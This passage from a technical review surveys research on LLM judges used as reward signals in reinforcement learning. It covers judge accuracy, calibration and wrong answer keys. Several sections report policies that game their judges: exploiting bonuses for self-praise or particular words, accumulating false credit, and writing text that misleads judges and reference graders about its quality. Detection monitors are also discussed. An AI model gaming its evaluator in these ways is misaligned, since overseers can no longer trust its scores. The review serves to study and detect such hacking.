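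The three outcomes were stable across three random seeds and appeared again with a 32-billion-parameter model. The main limitation is that all these errors were artificial and the task was narrow. A real judge has many errors at once, and they may interact. When Egashira and colleagues combined the rule against English with the reward for "Certainly", Qwen switched to Chinese and never exploited the reward for the word, while OLMo collapsed.

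### Occasional access to a trusted verifier

If an exact verifier is too expensive to use at every step, developers could use it at some steps and the faulty one at the rest. Egashira and colleagues found that using the exact verifier at one step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays. Collapse was harder to prevent. The "python" run still collapsed, though more slowly, when exact steps were sparse, and stopping the collapse required the exact verifier at every second step.

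During the exact steps, the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to solve the problem as well. The faulty verifier then accepted every response, so its steps produced no update, and all further learning came from the exact steps. This also explains the delay, since most of the training steps had no effect.

The method seems less promising for judges because subjective tasks have no exact verifier. A stronger judge or a human could fill that role, but the policy could still learn to exploit errors that both verifiers make.

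### When a policy discovers a judge's bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar experiment on open-ended tasks. One judge scored each response against a rubric, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a chosen feature. The features were particular words, a warm closing, self-praise and a rigid three-part format. Each of the eight runs trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with GRPO on either instruction-following prompts or HealthBench.

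The policy exploited the bonus in six of them. Wang and colleagues date the start of the hacking to the step at which the biased reward had diverged from the rubric score and the feature was common among high-scoring responses. They also computed an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking, by dividing the odds of finding the feature in a successful response by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one.

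| Prompts | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Start of hacking (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The bonus was the same size in every run, but the policy took seven times as long to find some features as others. Features that appeared alongside good work spread early, while those that appeared alongside poor work were held back at first by lower rubric scores. This is close to what Egashira and colleagues found with conditional advantage, although there were only six runs and the order in which the features spread does not fit the pattern perfectly.

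The policy never exploited the warm closing on instruction-following prompts or the three-part format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare in those settings for the policy to exploit, and that they might have spread with more training. A run that stopped at step 400 also would not have shown either case of self-praise, so a short run without hacking is weak evidence that a judge is safe.

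Once hacking had begun, its speed depended on how easily the model could produce the feature. In most runs, the feature became much more common within 100 steps. The exception was the three-part format, whose share of high-scoring responses took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. When asked to use that format, the model succeeded 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

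The run that began hacking latest ended with the lowest HealthBench score. Clean training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. The two runs that began hacking early ended slightly above the starting point, at 43.2 and 44.4, but the run in which self-praise emerged at step 460 fell to 36.1. Such damage may not show up on general benchmarks. After training on instructions, the self-praising policy scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark with a language-model judge, while the cleanly trained policy scored 8.5.

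### Growth of false credit under a weak judge

Mahmoud and colleagues studied errors that were already present in the judge. Every 25 steps, they calculated the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly credited rubric criteria that all three models on their stronger panel rejected.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. On the initial model's medical responses, only about 10% of the same judge's verdicts were false credits. The gap is so large because training reinforces whatever raises the score, and a false credit raises it as much as a real improvement does. The gap is probably also larger because newly credited criteria tend to be borderline cases, which judges get wrong more often, and because the share of false credit rises when real improvements run out.

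The medical policy's score on HealthBench peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training judge's scores kept rising. The share of false credit rose by a similar amount when the policy had 14 or 32 billion parameters, so using a larger policy did not prevent this.

With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The weaker judge gave about seven times as many false credits but made nearly the same kinds of mistakes. About a third of the mistakes came from giving full credit for part of a criterion, a third from crediting something the response only implied, and the rest from accepting loosely related content. Training barely changed this mix, so it seems to have multiplied errors the judge was already making.

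The stronger judge could not make up for what the rubric left out. Judges who did not see the rubric still preferred the untrained medical model. Under the stronger judge, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for criteria that required something to be present, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for criteria about accuracy or about what to leave out. The judge applied the rubric fairly well, but the rubric mostly rewarded adding content.

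### Noticing it during training

The training reward does not reveal these failures, because it keeps rising as they occur. The most direct check is a reference grader, a more trusted verifier that is not used in the updates. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the reference grader in a mathematics experiment. When they trained with a small verifier that they had fine-tuned for the task, the training reward diverged from GPT-4o's after about 450 iterations. This did not happen with the same verifier before fine-tuning, or with a rule-based checker.

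Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no other judge. They give the policy the rubric, have it write responses, and measure how much less probable those responses are under the same policy without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric. In all four main runs, it followed the panel's scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak score. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training, but it can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because it uses the rubric as its standard.

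Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the prompts, responses and scores in a training log and looks for a shortcut that has spread over time. Its estimates of when hacking began were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of one run with a gradual start. Simpler monitors that examined isolated steps missed the hacking in three of the six runs. All six logs contained hacking, so this comparison does not measure the false alarm rate.

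### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge might be harder to fool if it reasoned before scoring. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, with gpt-oss-120b as the reference grader. It rated about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and the team used its ratings to train smaller Qwen3 judges. Some judges learned to give a score directly, while others also learned to reproduce the grader's written reasoning and then underwent reinforcement learning on the accuracy of their scores. The team then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges, using GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

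Nearly all the policies eventually received close to the maximum score from their training judge. The reference grader's scores on 1,000 new prompts depended on the kind of training judge. The agreement figures below are Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Training judge | Agreement with reference grader | Reference grader's final scores for the policies |
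|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.90 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned without examples | 0.86 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from reference grader | 0.86 | High |
| 8B, reasoning copied from reference grader | 0.89 | High |

How often a judge agreed with the reference grader on a fixed set of responses did not predict whether policies would exploit that judge. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics agreed with the grader more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but policies still exploited the larger judge. Reward hacking began later with larger judges that did not use reasoning, and a KL penalty did not prevent it.

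The responses themselves weaken this apparent evidence for reasoning judges. The policies' scores from the reference grader rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 responses from one of these policies and found that it was no longer doing what users asked. It had learned to write text that misled the judge about the text's quality. The text also misled the reference grader, even after the team rewrote the grader's instructions to guard against it, and GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred this 8-billion-parameter policy to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

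The reasoning judges had learned to imitate the reference grader's reasoning, so they may have learned its weaknesses too. A policy that exploited those weaknesses would score well with both. Judges that had developed their own reasoning probably had different weaknesses, and exploiting those did not earn high scores from the reference grader. If this explanation is right, the low scores in the table are cases where the reference grader detected the hacking, and some of the high scores are cases where it didn't. A reference grader is useful only if its errors differ from the training judge's, and someone still has to read the responses.

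Judges can also fail more crudely. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which five of ten mathematics runs collapsed, mostly onto responses with no content, which the judge accepted.

### Wrong answer keys

Some systematic errors are tied to a particular prompt rather than to a feature of the response. If the answer key gives 42 for a problem whose answer is 36, the checker will reward 42 every time. The policy can learn to answer 42 to that problem, but this won't increase its reward on other problems. It finds no single exploit that works across prompts, and the damage tends to be gradual.

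Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with some or all of the answer keys replaced by the model's own wrong answers. When every key was wrong, the model's final accuracy was lower than after training with correct keys by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 points on AIME competition problems and 8.5 points on AMC competition problems. The average drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

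A wrong key makes the checker reject every correct answer, so the false negative rate is 100%. If a share m of the wrong responses match the key, the false positive rate is m, and

$$J=1-m-1=-m$$

An answer key taken from the model's own mistakes contains an answer the model already tends to give, so m is above zero and the average update favours that mistake. Average training reward was about two and a half times as high with these wrong keys as with the correct ones, but the policy learned less. When allowed several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model. But J does not predict which wrong keys do the most harm. It is close to zero for the random-number keys described earlier, yet those keys lowered accuracy below its starting level and did more harm than keys taken from the model's own mistakes.

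Human mistakes in the answer keys also did harm. Zhu and Kang checked 600 problems from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and had to correct 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected set than after training on the original.

These results seem to contradict the studies that found noise tolerable, but the measured losses are similar. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, their model lost 3.8 points on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang's policies lost a little over 3 points on the same test when half of the keys were wrong. The studies differ in what they compare the loss with. A loss of 3 points is small relative to a score in the seventies, but it is about a third of the 9-point gap between clean training and training on entirely wrong keys.

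If a question's rewards are flipped, any wrong answer is rewarded, so the reward is spread over many different mistakes. A wrong answer key instead rewards the same mistake every time the problem comes up, and such persistent errors don't average out.

Some false positives do almost no harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which faulty unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on new problems hardly changed. They conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. The evidence supports this across kinds of error, such as randomly flipped rewards and rewards for a keyword. Within one kind, the rate still matters, as the steady losses from incorrect answer keys show.

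### Traits that pass through scores

A judge may also have preferences unrelated to the task. Earlier research on "subliminal learning" found that a model trained on number sequences written by another model could pick up that model's preferences, such as a favourite animal. In reinforcement learning, the policy receives only scores for its own text and never sees text written by the judge.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a judge's scores alone can transmit its preference to a policy. Two small policies, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or numbers. Each policy's judge was a copy of the same model, prompted or fine-tuned to favor one animal, and the reward was the log-probability the judge assigned to the list. Each policy trained with GRPO for 80 steps. A paired run used a judge that favored a different animal, so that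 effects common to both judges would cancel.

Let B be the policy's average log-probability for the first animal's name minus that for the second's, on questions about its preferences. With ΔB₁ and ΔB₂ as the changes in B under the two judges, the measured transfer is

$$S=\tfrac12(\Delta B_1-\Delta B_2)$$

The policy's preference moved towards the judge's animal in 18 of the 46 usable combinations of policy, judge, type of list and animal pair. None of the other 28 showed a reliable shift the opposite way. In six of the 18, the lists contained only numbers. When Kim and Choi removed just the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, the shift towards the judge's animal disappeared in both combinations they tested, although the policy changed as much as before.

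Mentioning an animal in the judge's prompt made the judge slightly favour larger or smaller numbers, or words that shared letters with the animal's name. If writing lists with these features also happened to make the policy more likely to name that animal, the preference for the animal passed to the policy. Much of this effect came from the animal's name rather than the attitude specified in the prompt, since judges told to hate an animal kept most of the same preferences about numbers.

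The effects were small. A typical S of 0.035 changes the relative probability of the two names by about 7% between the paired runs. Kim and Choi sampled the policy's answers in twelve combinations. The animal it named shifted in only two of them, and neither result remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. They also tried judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers. After 80 steps, the policy's description of its own manner had moved towards the judge's preference in four of twelve combinations and away from it in two. The choices implied by its answer probabilities moved by at most one percentage point.

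The transfer also seems to depend on the judge and policy being the same model. No combination met the criterion when the judge came from the other model family or had 8 billion parameters. Developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot let a policy judge its own responses, but they use reasoned scores or comparisons rather than log-probabilities. The transfer persisted in the two combinations where Kim and Choi replaced the log-probabilities with ranks, so it does not require fine numerical detail. A rating from 1 to 10 would probably carry less of the trait because many of these lists would get the same score, but they did not test one.

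## Whether a more accurate judge trains a better policy

Accuracy, measured by how often a judge agrees with expert labels on a set of test responses, matters when choosing between judges for training, because a judge that is wrong too often can leave a policy worse than it was before. But accuracy doesn't account for several other things that affect training, including how far apart the judge's scores are and whether the test responses resemble the policy's own.

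### Accuracy and spread

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define accuracy as the share of response pairs that a reward puts in the right order. Suppose a policy writes four responses to a prompt with equal probability, and two rewards score them as follows:

| Response | True quality | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
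| B | 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.3 |

Reward 1 orders all six pairs correctly. Reward 2 swaps B and C, so it gets five of the six right. If training can adjust each response's probability separately, a small policy-gradient step raises average true quality in proportion to the covariance between the reward and true quality:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\tilde r, r^*)=\rho\,\sigma_{\tilde r}\,\sigma_{r^*}$$

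Here ρ is the correlation between the reward and true quality, and the two σ terms are their standard deviations. The covariance is 0.005 for Reward 1 and 0.04 for Reward 2, so the policy improves eight times as fast when trained on Reward 2, the less accurate reward.

Razin and colleagues prove a related result for language models in general. Let V be the average variance of the reward over the initial policy's responses. The time needed to raise true quality by a fixed amount is then at least proportional to

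$$V^{-1/3}$$

Reward 1 has a hundredth of Reward 2's variance, which raises this minimum time by a factor of about 4.6. The proof shows that when the variance is low, the gradient is small, and it cannot grow quickly because the higher derivatives of the objective are small too.

The same paper also proves that, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, training with a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slow. Training can be fast with a reward that orders almost every pair of responses wrongly, provided it scores one good response far above all the others. The best reward also depends on the policy, since a reward that clearly separates one model's responses may give another model's responses nearly equal scores.

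GRPO, however, divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which removes the reward's spread from the covariance formula. In the example, Reward 1 then gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and Reward 2 gives the same numbers with B and C swapped. The policy now improves 25% faster with the accurate reward than with the other. The argument about spread therefore applies most directly to algorithms that only subtract the mean, such as RLOO and Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, a narrow spread still does harm when scores tie exactly or when the gaps between them are smaller than the judge's noise.

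The main experiment used RLOO to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. Scores from ArmoRM, a strong reward model, were treated as true quality. Razin and colleagues trained five weaker reward models on pairs that ArmoRM had labelled, varying how many of the pairs came from the policy and how many from an existing dataset. They made a sixth reward by shrinking the differences between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The table shows three of the five learned rewards, with all rewards normalised to the same scale.

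| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on dataset responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from dataset responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward worked better than training on ArmoRM, although ArmoRM was also used to measure success. Across the six rewards other than ArmoRM, the gain in true quality after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. It correlated most strongly, at 0.94, with an average of variance and accuracy.

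The negative correlation with accuracy is due in large part to the squeezed reward, which the team built to be accurate but to train the policy slowly. Among the five learned rewards, those with more variance also ordered the policy's own responses more accurately, so these rewards can't separate the effect of variance from that of accuracy. The learned reward with the highest accuracy on the dataset had the lowest accuracy on the policy's responses, which shows the risk of testing a reward on responses the policy didn't write.

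The advantage of the less accurate rewards was also temporary. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under a learned reward and could fall as the policy exploited the reward's errors. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, training with the highest-variance model produced the largest rise in the score that model assigned, but the model was inaccurate, and true quality did not rise to match.

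### Three changes to the judge's instructions

Zhang, Li and colleagues (*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, 2026) changed the instructions given to rubric judges to test how judge accuracy relates to training. They trained two policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, on the Scale AI medical and scientific rubrics, using GRPO with eight responses per prompt. The training judge was either Qwen2.5-3B or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the trained policies on two test sets in each field, giving 16 comparisons for each change in instructions.

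The team measured accuracy by collecting responses and verdicts during training and comparing the verdicts with those of three stronger models. It did this in eight settings, one for each combination of policy, judge and field. In the standard setup, the judge assessed one criterion per call, wrote an explanation and then answered yes or no. The table shows the results of changing one part of this setup at a time.

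| Change | Trained policy | Judge accuracy | Groups with identical rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 | Better in 10 of 16 | Higher in 3 of 4 settings with the small judge, lower in 4 of 4 with the larger one | Fewer in 7 of 8 |
| Verdict before explanation | Best or joint best of three formats in 12 of 16 | Best of three formats in 5 of 8 | More in 6 of 8 |
| All criteria in one call | Better in 6 of 16 | Lower in 7 of 8 | More in 8 of 8 |

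The comparison between ratings and yes-or-no verdicts is the clearest case against relying on a judge's accuracy. When GPT-OSS-20B was the judge, ratings were less accurate than verdicts in every setting but trained the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings from the small judge were usually more accurate than its verdicts but trained the better policy in only three of eight. Zhang and colleagues think ratings help because they can distinguish between responses that receive the same verdict.

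However, the two accuracy figures measure slightly different things. A yes-or-no verdict is either right or wrong, while a rating gets partial credit based on how close it is to the average of the three reference ratings. A rating of 8 where the reference is 10 scores 0.8, although a yes-or-no judge would probably have said yes and scored 1. The result for the policies is also weak. Sixteen coin tosses give at least ten heads 23% of the time, and the 16 comparisons aren't independent because each trained policy was evaluated on two test sets.

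With the small judge, putting the verdict before the explanation gave a better policy than explaining first in all eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken explanation and then follow it. That could be why explaining first does harm, but it doesn't explain why a verdict followed by an explanation also beat a verdict alone in 12 of 16 comparisons. An explanation that follows the verdict can't influence it, so this second difference must come from the wording of the instructions or from chance.

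These results are also evidence that ties don't explain everything. With the small judge, putting the verdict first produced more tied pairs in all four settings but still trained better policies. In one medical setting, 39% of groups had identical rewards early in training when the larger judge gave only a verdict, compared with 6% when it explained first. The resulting policies scored almost the same on HealthBench, 0.262 and 0.261.

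Judging every criterion in one call made the small judge less accurate and training worse. The judge became more lenient, especially on criteria in roughly the first half of the rubric. In the worst case, the share of groups with identical rewards rose from 2.6% to 33.8%, and the policy's score on the scientific rubrics fell from 0.516 to 0.494.

The team repeated the tests with Qwen2.5-7B as both policy and judge. Ratings gave higher scores in three of four comparisons, as did putting the verdict first instead of last. Judging all criteria together gave higher scores in two. These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run and have no error estimates. Putting the verdict first made its largest difference on the medical rubrics, where the score fell from 0.533 to 0.498.

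### Agreement within a prompt

A judge can agree closely with experts overall and still rank the responses to each prompt poorly. Suppose two responses to an easy prompt deserve 0.9 and 0.8, and two responses to a hard prompt deserve 0.3 and 0.2. A judge gives them 0.8, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3. Across all four responses the correlation is 0.95, because the judge scores responses to the easy prompt higher than responses to the hard one. But it gives the worse response to each prompt the higher score, so once GRPO subtracts the group means, every advantage has the wrong sign.

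*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this gap for best-of-n selection, in which a judge picks one of several finished responses. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 after each prompt's average was subtracted. Choosing GPT-5's top-scored response gave 21% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have given.

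Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores, but these differences don't help to choose between responses to the same prompt. GPT-5 also used only about 20 distinct values on its 100-point scale, so two-thirds of pairs tied. When Landesberg asked it to compare pairs directly, almost no pairs tied, and the share of the possible improvement it achieved rose from 21% to 61% on a set of matched pairs. But in a stricter test with four responses and a fixed token budget, scoring each response separately did better than comparing pairs.

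The choice of test responses can also make a judge look better than it is. Adding one deliberately unhelpful response per prompt raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although it was no better at separating the other four. Judging several samples from one policy is a harder test. In a pilot with 24 prompts and all responses from one model, the overall correlation was 0.70, but selecting responses with the judge achieved only 2% of the possible improvement.

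For choosing between judges, though, the overall figure did better than this suggests. Landesberg compared five judges on 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
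| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Ranking the five judges by overall correlation gives the same order as ranking them by their results in selection, while ranking them by within-prompt correlation swaps the second and third. Five judges are too few to establish a rule, but in this sample overall correlation overstated how well the judges ranked responses, though the best judge still had the highest correlation.

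Landesberg ran no training, and a judge that selects responses poorly may still be useful for training. Selection makes one choice per prompt, while training averages many updates, so a small positive correlation within prompts can move the policy in the right direction. But a policy in training can also learn to write whatever the judge overrates, whereas a selector is limited to a fixed set of responses.

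### Benchmark accuracy and training results

For questions with reference answers, a large difference in accuracy seems to predict which verifier trains a better policy. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a test of 2,000 human-labeled responses, half of them correct. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on mathematics problems, using a rule-based checker and four judges from the benchmark as verifiers. The judges' accuracies were 61% for Llama-3.2-3B, 81% for Qwen3-1.7B, 92% for Qwen3-4B and 95% for GPT-OSS-20B. According to Gupta and Joshi, the two less accurate judges made the policy worse than it was before training, while the other two improved it. The experiment can't show where between 81% and 92% the change happens, because it included no judge in that range.

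When half the responses are correct, accuracy converts directly to Youden's index:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1+J}{2}$$

An accuracy of 81% therefore corresponds to a J of about 0.62. If the errors were random, a judge with that J should only slow learning. The decline suggests that some of Qwen3-1.7B's errors were systematic, or that its J was much lower on the training problems than on the benchmark.

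A benchmark's mix of responses can also change which verifier looks better. On the standard test, GPT-4o scored 93% and the rule-based checker Math-Verify scored 67%. On a harder version, built from responses on which five models had disagreed, Math-Verify scored 76% and GPT-4o scored 73%. About 71% of the responses in that version were wrong, so a verifier that rejected everything would have scored about 71%.

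A much more accurate judge can also bring little benefit in training. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models to compare responses with reference answers. Their 7-billion-parameter version classified 97.5% of test responses correctly, compared with 65.9% for Math-Verify. But Gupta and Joshi report that training with xVerify as the reward improved results by only 0.8 points over training with Math-Verify.

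Part of the accuracy gap came from questions that Math-Verify handles badly, such as multiple choice, where it scored 54%. The gap was smaller on mathematics, at 96.4% to 86.7%. Policies can also adapt to a strict checker. Gupta and Joshi note that a policy learned to add the answer box that Math-Verify looks for, which would remove some of the false rejections during training. Accuracy on a fixed test set still includes those errors after the policy has stopped triggering them.

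For general instructions, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) has a judge check each response against a list of requirements written for that instruction. Each requirement is meant to be objective and to cover one aspect of quality. Gupta and Joshi report that this judge was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs, but trained better policies. This is possibly because RewardBench tests judges on different responses from those the policy writes, as in Razin and colleagues' experiment. The policy could still exploit the checklists, and in early experiments it sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself.

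Accuracy still matters. In Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments, for example, a stronger judge reduced the loss in overall quality. But a lead of a few points on a benchmark is a poor reason to prefer one judge over another, particularly if the benchmark uses other models' responses.

### What to measure instead

Gupta and Joshi propose reporting the false positive and false negative rates separately, or J with a confidence interval. They recommend measuring these on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training, because the rates can change as the policy learns.

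If a judge wrongly accepts 10% of bad responses, an estimate of that rate from 200 bad responses has a 95% confidence interval of about four percentage points either way. A policy that is right 90% of the time must write about 2,000 responses to produce 200 bad ones, so the final false positive rate usually takes the most labels to measure.

Graded scores have no false positive rate unless someone sets a pass mark. The closest equivalents are the correlation with trusted scores within each prompt and the share of groups with identical rewards. A signal-to-noise test is also useful, but it can't show whether differences between scores reflect differences in quality.

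Gupta and Joshi also recommend tracking a reference grader's scores alongside the training reward and reporting results from both the best and the final checkpoint. Under their protocol, researchers also report the verifier's version and settings, the share of its outputs that were invalid, and the variation between training runs.

A developer choosing between two judges could also train a policy briefly with each and compare the policies using the same reference grader. This measures the combined effect of accuracy, spread and ties, but a short trial favours judges that produce fast early improvement and may end before the policy learns to exploit the judge.

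## Calibrating and debiasing a judge

A developer can try to correct an existing judge instead of looking for a better one. Calibration adjusts a judge's stated probabilities to match how often it is right, and debiasing makes its verdicts less sensitive to the order, length and style of the responses. Either can improve a judge's results on a test set, but in training, much of the effect of calibration disappears when the algorithm compares responses within a group.

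### Measuring calibration

Suppose a judge gives each of 100 answers a 0.9 probability of being correct. The judge is calibrated at that value if about 90 of them are correct, and overconfident if only 70 are.

Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this check to all of a judge's probabilities. It sorts the predictions into bins, usually ten of equal width, and averages the gap between the judge's mean probability in each bin, p̄_m, and the share of correct answers there, c_m:

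$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|c_m-\bar p_m\big|$$

where n_m of the n predictions fall in bin m. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_i (p_i-r^*_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. The table compares four judges on the same 200 answers. Half of the answers are to easy prompts, which the policy gets right 90% of the time, and half are to hard prompts, which it gets right 10% of the time.

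| Judge | ECE | Brier score | Separates answers to the same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 0.9 to 100 answers (70 correct) and 0.3 to the rest (30 correct) | 0.10 | 0.23 | Yes |
| The same judge, with 0.9 corrected to 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Gives 0.5 to everything | 0 | 0.25 | No |
| Gives 0.9 on easy prompts and 0.1 on hard ones | 0 | 0.09 | No |

The third judge has no calibration error because it always outputs the average success rate. The Brier score penalises it for being uninformative, which is why Agnihotri and Kapoor give the Brier score more weight than ECE. But the Brier score also improves when a judge can tell easy prompts from hard ones. The fourth judge therefore has the best results on both measures, even though it gives every answer to a prompt the same score and so provides no training signal for GRPO.

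ECE also depends on bin width, and overestimates can cancel underestimates within a bin. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) therefore relies mainly on the Kuiper statistic, which adds up the errors in order of confidence and needs no bins.

### What calibration changes inside a group

The effect of a correction on the update depends on its form and on the advantage formula:

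| Correction | Subtracting the mean only | Also dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the same amount to every score | No effect | No effect |
| Multiplies every score by the same positive number | Changes the size of the update | No effect |
| Applies an increasing curve to every score | Changes the spacing, keeps the order | Changes the spacing, keeps the order |
| Differs between responses | Can change the order | Can change the order |

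The usual calibration method, the Platt correction, belongs in the third row. It converts the judge's probability p to log-odds, applies a slope a and a shift b, and converts back:

$$r=\sigma\!\left(a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}+b\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function. A program chooses a and b to make the labels in a small sample as probable as possible. Agnihotri and Kapoor's values were a = 1.036 and b = −0.556, which turn probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 into 0.85, 0.36 and 0.06. In a group of three responses with those scores, the GRPO advantages change from +1.22, 0 and −1.22 to +1.30, −0.18 and −1.13. The order is the same, but the policy now learns to avoid the middle response slightly.

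If a group's scores take only two values, even this effect disappears under GRPO, because the advantages depend only on how many responses have each value. The effect also disappears when rewards are based on rank. A correction that differs between prompts, such as a separate curve for hard problems, can't reorder the responses to any one prompt either.

Calibration has a clearer benefit when the algorithm only subtracts the mean. If the responses that a judge scores at r have an average true reward of r, the covariance between score and true reward equals the variance of the score:

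$$\mathrm{Cov}(r,r^*)=\mathrm{Var}(r)$$

The policy improves in proportion to that covariance, so a wide spread in a calibrated judge's scores reflects real differences. For training, the spread has to reflect real differences among responses to the same prompt, which calibration over a mixed set of prompts doesn't guarantee, as the fourth judge shows.

### Token probabilities and option orders

A judge that prints a 7 may have been almost as likely to print an 8. If developers can see the judge's token probabilities, they can replace the printed rating with the probability-weighted average of all possible ratings. With probabilities of 0.1 for a 6, 0.6 for a 7 and 0.3 for an 8, the score is 7.2.

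Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, give an example of two judgments that would both print a 5 but have probability-weighted average scores of 4.99 and 4.70. For Prometheus-2, a 7-billion-parameter judge, using the average instead of the printed score raised the mean Pearson correlation with reference scores across four benchmarks from 0.591 to 0.607, but lowered Kendall's τ, which measures how consistently pairs are ordered, from 0.493 to 0.478. Averages also break ties, so GRPO may enlarge differences that are only noise. Zhang and colleagues also trained judges to reduce the squared error of this average. Their 32-billion-parameter judge reached a correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.63 after supervised training, but they did not use it to train a policy.

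Token probabilities are less useful for telling right verdicts from wrong ones once a judge has reasoned at length. Radharapu and colleagues tested seven such judges and found that the highest-probability measure ranked a right verdict above a wrong one between 44% and 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Order averaging means asking the judge the same question with its options in different orders and averaging the probability of each option. This can change how responses rank because the order may affect some responses' scores more than others. Suppose a judge gives response A a 0.70 probability of being correct when "correct" is the first option and 0.50 when it is the second, while response B gets 0.66 and 0.62. A is ahead in the first order, but B is ahead after averaging, by 0.64 to 0.60.

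Averaging a judge's results over both orders of two options doubles the number of judge calls. Agnihotri and Kapoor found that this raised the accuracy of an ordinary 27-billion-parameter judge by 5.4 points on one benchmark and 8.8 on another. It raised the accuracy of their own judge, which was less sensitive to order, by at most 0.8 points. Averaging removes only the effect of order and leaves any preference for length or confident wording in place.

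### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small model that predicts something from another model's internal activations. Radharapu and colleagues trained probes on a judge's last-token activations to predict whether its verdict was right, with the Brier score as the loss. The judge stays unchanged.

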